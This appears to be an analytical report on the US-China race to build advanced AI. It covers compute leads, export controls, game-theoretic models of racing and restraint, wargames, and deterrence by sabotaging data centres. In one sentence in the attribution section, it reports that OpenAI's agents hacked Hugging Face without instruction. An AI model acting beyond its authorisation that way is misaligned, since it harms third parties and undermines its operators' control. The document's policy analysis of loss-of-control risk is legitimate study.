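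Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) could end a lead overnight. The thief gets a working copy without training one, but still needs chips to run it at scale and may not know how to build the next model. The average gaps above don't measure this risk. A government that relied on a six-month lead would have to keep the weights secure for all six months.

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can get a copy without stealing it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. People outside rival superpowers can benefit too. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

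A given ability gets cheaper even without copying. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which seven models built an online coffee shop from the same instructions, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35, so low prices are not unique to China. Once cheap models can do a task well, the leader gets no advantage at that task from its best model.

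### What keeps the leader ahead

Compute is the leader's most important protection. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. A company with more compute can train larger models, serve more users, and run more experiments, which is what AI companies use most of their compute for. Epoch AI doubts that clever engineering and copying can fully make up for a tenfold difference. Qian thinks China's abundant electricity can't make up for it either, because China lacks advanced chips and memory.

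A lead in time changes much less than the compute advantage behind it. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, then one doubling adds about three months. A follower that doubled its compute while the leader's stayed the same would close the gap by only those three months. These rough figures suggest that modest changes in the supply of chips won't transform the race.

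Secrecy also prolongs a lead, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their best models back for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured gap for this reason. A company that holds a model back gives up sales.

The third protection is the leader's own AI, which is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks using the best models more for research could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same.

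### What a few months are worth

Suppose a capability doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, that is a factor of 2. With a one-month doubling time, it is 16.

AISI's work on hacking provides a real doubling time for the formula. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means the leader's AI can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's AI can. With AISI's previous estimate of eight months, the factor would be only 1.4 to 1.8.

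An intelligence explosion would change this, but how much depends on when the follower speeds up. Say the leader is four months ahead and both sides start with a four-month doubling time. The leader then switches to doubling every month. If the follower's capability at the start is 1, the numbers look like this:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After 4 months | 32 | 2 | 16 |
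| After 8 months, if the follower sped up at month 4 | 512 | 32 | 16 |
| After 8 months, if the follower never sped up | 512 | 4 | 128 |

After four months, the follower reaches the level at which the leader took off. If it can take off too, the gap stays at a factor of 16, but if it can't, perhaps because it has too few chips, the gap keeps growing. If the follower had copied the faster methods at the start, the gap would have stayed at a factor of 2, and the leader would be one month ahead.

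This is why the dispute over an intelligence explosion matters to strategy. People who expect doublings every month can reasonably see a four-month lead as a major military asset, while those who expect roughly today's pace should see it as a modest one. A speed-up of 1.9 times, METR's estimate for Anthropic, would fall in between, raising the advantage from a four-month lead from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 3.7.

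These factors don't measure power. In a joint test of hacking abilities in July 2026, the UK and US institutes found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best US models succeeded in six or seven (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The difference might not matter to an attacker that can keep trying, since ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give it about a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulation had no active defenders, and on a real network the early failures might expose the attacker.

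On a test of attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, retrying would have helped less. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Two sets of models can therefore perform similarly at one job and very differently at another. A country with many more chips can also run many more copies of its models, which no benchmark score reflects.

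Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

### Have export controls widened the gap?

The measured gap between US and Chinese AI has not clearly widened since the US chip controls began in October 2022, but this doesn't prove the controls have failed. Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023, so it doesn't cover the period before the controls, and China might have caught up by now without them.

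The case for the controls is that Chinese companies lack compute more than anything else. Anthropic, which competes with them, argues that they have world-class researchers and stay close only through distillation and loopholes in the controls. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening. According to Epoch AI, the limits on chipmaking equipment also make it more expensive for China to mass-produce its own chips. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

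The most direct evidence is from November 2026, when Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed new models because it had less access to advanced chips. The US government had tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware estimates that the overall gap could grow to nine months, but this assumes American companies will also succeed in restricting distillation, so the controls would cause only part of the increase.

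Even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have less compute than American ones, because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Smuggling and foreign rentals have also weakened the controls. Even if the controls had halved China's compute, they would have added only about three months to the American lead, at a rough estimate of three months per doubling.

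The controls also give China a reason to stop depending on American chips. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to run on Huawei chips. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It was less certain about later years, when China has a better chance of catching up in chipmaking.

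## Why leaders who fear losing choose to race

A government that doubts AGI would bring lasting dominance can still join a race to build it, simply because it fears what a rival would do after winning. Political scientists call this kind of problem the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. When one state arms to protect itself, others can't be sure it won't attack them, so they arm too. They all spend more, and none is safer. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that the dilemma is worse when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike.

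Defensive and offensive AI capabilities look very alike. A model that can find the weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in someone else's, and outsiders can't tell from the size of a data centre what its owner plans to do with it. Statements of good intent don't help much. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia an obvious reason to worry about their security.

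Several researchers have modeled this problem as games with explicit payoffs. They disagree about whether two rivals who fear losing can stop racing, mostly because they differ on a single assumption about what the rivals want.

### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

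A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The follower can do one of two things:

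- Let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so this is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- Overtake, by setting its own safety level just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, so this is worth about s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader will lose the race if it chooses a safety level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, so it goes no higher. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The leader can choose complete safety without losing the race only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

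This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead would give the winner time to make its systems safe. But the lead has to be large compared with the hostility between the two sides, and the leader can lose it. If the follower catches up by stealing the leader's model, Δ and the safety level both fall to 0.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ = 1. At that value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

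| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column, except at higher values of μ when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

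Surprisingly, the race in this model becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know has to choose a safety level for the average case. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions, and a team that knows it is weak will gamble. A team that knows it is well ahead can be more careful, but that never makes up for the extra risk in the other cases. The paper acknowledges that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so the result doesn't imply that governments should hide their progress from each other.

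These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1 or converted a six-month lead into units of safety. And because the teams in the model can't leave the race or agree to slow down, the model explains why competitors cut corners once they are racing, but not why they started.

### Accepting one risk to avoid another

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of the system, possibly causing human extinction. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China would then either lose control of its system or gain a decisive advantage, and the United States considers these outcomes equally bad. It therefore decides to build, because it sees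 a 10% risk of disaster if it does and a 20% risk if it doesn't.

The leaders in this example have compared two risks and taken the smaller one. They aren't reckless or ignorant of the danger, and they don't want to rule the world.

The example generalises easily. Let p be the chance of losing control if the state builds, and q the chance that the rival builds if the state doesn't. Let k be how bad a rival's superintelligence would be compared with losing control of one's own, where k = 1 means equally bad. The state builds if

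p < kq

With q = 20%, it will accept any risk of losing control below 20% if k = 1, but only a risk below 10% if k = 0.5. The physicist Arthur Compton had a k close to 0. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

This inequality ignores the benefits of winning, which would make building more attractive. It also overstates the case for building by assuming that building first would certainly stop the rival, which is doubtful given the earlier discussion of nuclear deterrence.

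The most important simplification is that q is fixed, when China's decision depends partly on what it expects the United States to do. If each government thinks the other will probably build, each has a reason to build, and both turn out to be right. If a believable agreement lowered q to 5%, the same American leaders, with the same fears and the same 10% risk, would hold back.

### If both sides would rather stop

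In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint but defects if it expects the other to defect. Promises to cooperate hold in a prisoner's dilemma only if someone can enforce them, whereas in a trust dilemma each side will keep its promise as long as it believes the other will.

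Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They think building superintelligence could start a war, end in loss of control or destroy the builder's political system. If these dangers are large enough, a state has no reason to build it when its rival isn't doing so.

Their paper illustrates this with a table of payoffs, but two of the entries appear to be the wrong way round. As printed, a state gets 2 if it alone shows restraint and 0 if it alone races. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the text. Swapping the two numbers gives a real trust dilemma (state A's payoff comes first):

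| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let t be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. A expects a payoff of 10t from restraint and 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, from racing. Restraint is better when 10t > 1 + t, so t must be above 1/9, or about 11%. A state could think its rival was probably cheating and still expect to do better by keeping to the agreement. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that checks on compliance would not need to be close to perfect.

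That conclusion depends heavily on payoffs made up for illustration. The paper says that states see being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome, on a par with human extinction. Yet in its table, a state that holds back while its rival races is only one point worse off than if both had raced. If that state's payoff were −9 instead of 0, holding back would be the better choice only if it were more than about 56% confident that its rival would hold back too. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but one much harder to escape, and a government that thought its rival was probably cheating would race.

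### When the prize outweighs the risk

Abraham and colleagues at RAND get different results from a more detailed model. Two countries each choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated path that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets A, and the other gets B, the benefit of using the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x of being first, which is below 0.5. If both or neither accelerate, each has a 50% chance. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

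If the rival is on the baseline path, a country that accelerates gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. (Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game.) If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will pay c anyway, so joining in always pays.

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80 = 16. A country's payoffs for two values of c are then:

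| | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay on the baseline path | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| It stays on the baseline path alone | 34 | 24 |

At c = 10, a country prefers to accelerate even if it is sure the rival won't. At c = 20 it would rather not, but it needs a lot of trust. The payoffs imply that staying on the baseline path pays only if the probability that the rival will do the same is above

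(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

which here is 16/20, or 80%. If the result is above 1, no amount of trust is enough and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman's corrected payoffs fit this formula exactly, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9. The two papers are therefore closer than they seem, since both describe a game that changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma as the danger grows relative to the prize. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks the prize is a decisive advantage should also think the danger is enormous, while Abraham and colleagues make no assumption about the size of either.

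The one real difference in the options is that the RAND countries can choose how carefully to build AGI but cannot decide against building it. Agreeing to the baseline path is therefore a promise to go more slowly, which may be easier to make than a promise to stop, but also easier to evade.

The RAND model also assumes that both governments see the risks in the same way. If one thinks c is 20 and the other thinks it is 10, the second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will accelerate too. So a government that becomes convinced of the danger can't stop the race unless it also convinces its rival and knows that it has succeeded.

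Time can make restraint easier or harder. In a second version of the model, the game has many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with probability r, which ends the game. In every round without AGI, both countries collect ordinary returns on their AI work. If each country has to pick one path and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

r / (1 − r) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

C is the ordinary return per round when both countries are on the baseline path, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. In the example with c = 10, the expression in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds if the return per round is at least 0.7 higher on the baseline path than from accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it has to be more than 6 higher. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. It is also doubtful that the cautious path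 has the higher return today, since most of the revenue from AI models seems to go to the companies at the frontier.

Each country can also stay on the baseline path and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This threat can keep both from accelerating while AGI is a long way off and both do better in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. It does little to deter a country that expects to have AGI before anyone notices what it is doing.

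*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Wonder weapons, the chance to strike first and repeated play all make the outcome worse. Repeated play can help in the RAND model, so whether it encourages cooperation depends on what happens between rounds. Prospects improve in the last version of Root's model, which adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These risks could create the conditions for an agreement to limit the spread of AGI.

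### Would a leader build AGI if the rival had stopped?

All these models depend on how a leader compares winning alone with mutual restraint. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the leader prefers winning alone and a trust dilemma if the leader prefers mutual restraint. A practical test is whether a president who knew for certain that China had stopped would still want the United States to build superintelligence.

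Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty suggest that he would expect a state to keep racing even if its rival stopped. But Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, and such a state gains little from beating a rival that has stopped.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026 by a philosophy teacher, works out where one game turns into the other. Let W be how good it is to win with a superintelligence that stays under control, D how bad it is to lose control, and p the chance of losing control. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when

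p > W / (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side prefers mutual restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing whom the essay criticises, says that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. He would be right only if the benefit of winning were greater than the harm of losing control.

The formula doesn't include the harm from losing the race, so someone who is terrified of Chinese dominance but thinks superintelligence is very dangerous is still in a trust dilemma. Their fear does, however, increase the trust they need before restraint is worth the risk, as the −9 did in Katzke and Futerman's table.

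The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk from AI at 10% or more. If they also think losing control is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should prefer a world in which everybody stops. Their companies still compete, but rivals who don't trust each other will race in both games, so we can't tell from the racing alone which game they are playing.

A good objection to the trust dilemma is that states don't have preferences of their own. People make the decisions, and they may value winning more than the citizens they act for do. A president gets the credit for a victory, and the head of an AI company gets money and power. One reader of the essay adds that a leader might hope superintelligence would let them live almost forever. According to the essay, probably not many people in government think this way, but heads of AI companies might.

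Suppose citizens think losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. Their leader agrees with them about how bad losing control is, but values winning three times as much. The formula then gives a threshold of 10% for the citizens and 25% for the leader. If the risk of losing control is 15%, the citizens prefer mutual restraint, but their leader would build even if the rival had stopped.

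There is some evidence that citizens are more cautious. The essay cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. The survey doesn't show what people would choose if they thought China was about to win.

Losing control of a superintelligence would also kill or disempower the leaders, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but this only limits how far their interests can differ from everyone else's. Katzke and Futerman's argument is convincing for leaders who mainly want their country to survive but much weaker for leaders who want to win, and the models can't be used to determine which kind is in charge.

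### What people do when they play the race

Role-playing games give some idea of how people behave under this kind of pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In each turn, every team chose how to divide its research effort and took up to two policy actions without knowing the others' choices. Teams could keep their decisions secret. A facilitator decided what happened as a result of each turn's choices.

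Players in the game usually raced. Company teams stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, much as the Armstrong model would predict. They sided with their own governments, so the game tended to split into American and Chinese blocs. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the game at the same time, so there was no single winner. In many races, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

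Cooperation in the games was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it on companies. Teams that had agreed to slow down and work on safety still struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors. This roughly fits a trust dilemma, but players would also cheat on agreements in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper doesn't report whether those who cheated wanted to win or feared that others were cheating.

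TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game session in Paris whose 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The session shows how easily a defensive move can backfire, and also how much power the moderator has. The ruling may well be realistic, but a different moderator might have decided that the ban simply slowed China down.

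These results call for caution for other reasons too. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and the paper's summary uses words like "often" and "generally" instead of counts. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, so many players were already interested in the risks of AI. Five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, where such interest is especially common. The game is also partly intended to raise awareness of those risks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's own exercises about crises on the way to AGI.

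Better record-keeping would fix only some of this. The rules of Intelligence Rising include a path to radically transformative AI, so the game can't show whether such AI is possible or how decisive it would be. Players also have no voters, generals or shareholders to answer to, and nobody dies if they get it wrong. Real leaders do face those consequences, which might make them more careful or put them under more pressure to win. The games can reveal ways a race could go wrong, but not how likely each one is.

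After four years of running the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had become more worried about war and more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They now consider such guarantees, for democracies and non-democracies alike, critical to a good outcome. Judging by the models, if losing the race no longer meant losing one's independence, enmity would fall, the leader could take more precautions, and a state would risk less by showing restraint. But the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming strong enough to break it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

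## How a rival could stop the leader, and the risk of war

A government that is losing a race to superintelligence can attack the leader's project instead of speeding up or accepting defeat. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage should also expect rivals to attack before the owner gains that advantage. China's security depends on its ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If an American project might take that ability away, China would have reason to see the project as a threat to its survival.

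Such an attack is called preventive because it is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. It could begin with hacking, or with conventional weapons aimed at data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman also consider tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker would be betting that the war stayed limited, since the United States would want to avoid a nuclear exchange too. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because leaders could expect a milder response to them.

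The attacker also has to act early. Katzke and Futerman think only a very rapid leap in ability could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would keep up with a gradual one or intervene. A rapid leap gives little warning, so a frightened government might attack on suspicion, months before anyone knew whether the project would work.

### Could a leader race without provoking an attack?

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. They argue that each one undermines the case for racing:

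- The rival doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has lost its main reason to hurry.
- The United States keeps its project secret. Energy use, supply chains and the activities of researchers would probably give the project away, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- The rival thinks it can win. It then has less reason to attack, but the race has to be so close that the leader has no spare time to make its system safe.

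The argument about secrecy is the most convincing. The one about an unaware rival is weaker, because a government might race in case its rival becomes aware later, or because it wants to dominate. Katzke and Futerman rule out the desire to dominate by assuming that states mainly want to survive.

A rival might also know it is losing and stay calm because it trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it. That would be good for peace, but it would mean the winner couldn't dominate. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues more generally that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner won't rule the world, and if AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve it.

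A rival has less reason to attack if it can keep up by stealing the leader's models. Better security at American companies would therefore protect the American lead but might also make war more likely. Extreme security could also make the project a better target if it meant moving all of it to a few guarded sites. CNAS recommends that the United States itself prepare to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China builds it first.

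### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper proposes a theory of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, by hacking or, if necessary, by bombing, so it has less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the United States and China are already in this position.

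For the threat to work, rivals have to notice the attempt in time and be able to do enough damage. The leader also has to believe they would go through with it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the theory on all three points. It argues, for instance, that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. It also describes security at most AI companies as remarkably lax.

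The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading in one respect, because a state that relies on sabotage has to move first, based on a guess about what its rival is building. That is closer to bombing a half-finished reactor than to nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait until it is attacked before it responds.

The guess would be difficult because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the models inside it can do. In the RAND collection, political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because most of the important progress is in private code, data and computing clusters. METR relied on inside access to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to steal the same kind of information. Given the state of security, it might succeed, but it could still misread what it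 had stolen.

Even with good intelligence, a rival would still have to decide when to act. AI Frontiers suggests that if a state let AI start improving itself in a runaway loop, even its allies would be alarmed, because they would also suffer if the state lost control of the AI. But AI is taking over research gradually, and Claude's share of research at Anthropic had reached 26% by August 2026. Anyone who proposes automated research as the red line has to explain whether China should have acted at 10%, should act at 50% or should wait for 100%. CNAS raises a similar problem with AGI, which might not arrive as a distinct event or in a way outsiders could observe.

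Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that governments have enough foresight to consider aggressive measures. AI Frontiers replies that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, even when little is at stake. That is a good answer for espionage and hacking, but a head of government would have to order a missile strike on a nuclear power, and would first have to believe much of the argument about superintelligence.

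### How much damage would sabotage do?

Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. They cite differing views from Hendrycks's group, Abecassis, and the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr.

The earlier figures on compute suggest that an attacker would have to destroy a great deal of it. If American companies have a 16-fold advantage in compute and each doubling is worth about three months, destroying half of their compute would set them back about three months. China would have to destroy about 94% of their compute to remove the advantage altogether. A three-month delay would still matter to a follower only four to eight months behind, but the attacker would probably have to strike repeatedly.

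This calculation may understate what clever sabotage could do. Subtly corrupted training data could waste months of work before anyone noticed, and after finding sabotage once, the leader might stop trusting its own models. But an attack on buildings would not destroy the researchers' knowledge or any copies of the models stored elsewhere. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that probably wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. It slowed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it.

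The leader can also make sabotage harder. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack:

1. Protect the project by hardening, hiding or backing up its facilities.
2. Threaten to retaliate.
3. Reassure the rival, for example by being more open or sharing technology.

Protecting data centres from sabotage works against MAIM, which depends on their staying vulnerable. Rivals can't deter a leader whose project they can't sabotage, and a rival that expects this to happen may attack while it still can.

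Retaliation is hard to threaten if nobody can be sure who attacked. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, which Predd and colleagues describe, included seven two-hour games about this problem between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China ran an influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players acting as US policymakers struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to respond. The games suggest that covert sabotage would be tempting, because the attacker might escape punishment. They are not evidence that China would carry out such attacks, because RAND wrote the attacks into the scenario.

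Slow attribution is also dangerous because a government might blame the wrong culprit. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though no one had told them to. If something similar happened to a military contractor during a crisis, American officials could easily mistake it for a Chinese attack.

### Did CNAS recommend bombing Chinese data centres?

American strategists have begun to consider sabotage with the United States as the attacker. In September 2026, news sites reported that Jacob Stokes of CNAS wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* made it sound as if he had called for bombing them.

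The CNAS report is more cautious than the headlines. Its summary recommends an exercise to work out when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and doesn't mention military force. In the full report, Stokes wants the government to examine whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or kinetic measures would be feasible. According to TechRadar, he calls kinetic attacks, meaning missiles and bombs, the final and most dangerous option. He prefers cyberattacks, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted in Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). CNAS therefore recommended studying kinetic measures but did not recommend an attack. The report also explicitly declines to judge whether AGI will arrive and explores what would follow if it did, although Wilkins and TechRadar both write that it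 treats AGI as inevitable.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called the report "highly inflammatory" and stressed that people connected with CNAS have gone on to hold senior jobs in Washington. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. The article isn't government policy, but it shows how the other side can see a think tank's contingency planning as a threat.

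TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres in self-defence. Ethics aside, the strategic logic applies to both countries, but China currently has more reason to consider an attack because the United States is ahead. TechRadar reports that, in another conflict, Iran has already hit some of the data centres of Amazon's cloud business with missiles.

### Would a nuclear power take the risk?

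States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have gone to war before, but Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. On this last point they cite Wildeford and Delaney, and a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

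Nuclear history mostly supports the doubters. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it later expanded its weapons programme in secret. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China couldn't yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A strike on China's or the United States' AI programme today would be far riskier, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

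Rendall and colleagues still think war is possible. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles near its coast. They think a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

A rough calculation shows why that evidence would matter so much. Let d be the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, s the share of that risk an attack would remove, and w the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If the attacker considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, attacking is better than doing nothing when

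d × s > w

Suppose hacking would remove 20% of the risk of domination and missile strikes would remove 60%. These numbers and those in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Reduction in the risk of domination if d = 30% | Reduction if d = 80% | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 points | 16 points | 1% |
| Missile strikes | 18 points | 48 points | 30% |

Hacking makes sense to the attacker in both cases. Missile strikes make sense only when d is 80%, and they are then slightly better than hacking. This is because the attacker is more afraid of doing nothing, not because the strikes have become safer or more effective. But a government that considered nuclear war twice as bad as domination wouldn't launch the missiles in either case.

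A rival would decide whether to attack based on the value of d it believes. Fearon may be right that AI can't defeat nuclear deterrence, but as Mueller points out, a government that thinks otherwise could still attack. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence may underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but they are also less likely to start a war to prevent it. Persuading governments that superintelligence would be all-powerful could therefore make war more likely, even when the aim is to stop the race.

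A war could also start without anyone deciding to attack an AI project. Military AI could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that is losing ground might hand decisions about launching nuclear weapons to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Because AI is hard to measure, two governments could both expect to win the same war. One might be wrong because its opponent had secretly hacked its systems before the fighting started.

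### Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would also increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into a war. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

American AI companies rely on Taiwan's factories for much of their computing power, while export controls deny Chinese companies many of the most advanced chips. America's AI programme might therefore lose more than China's if the factories stopped working. A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence could see this as a reason to blockade or invade Taiwan, or at least as one less reason not to.

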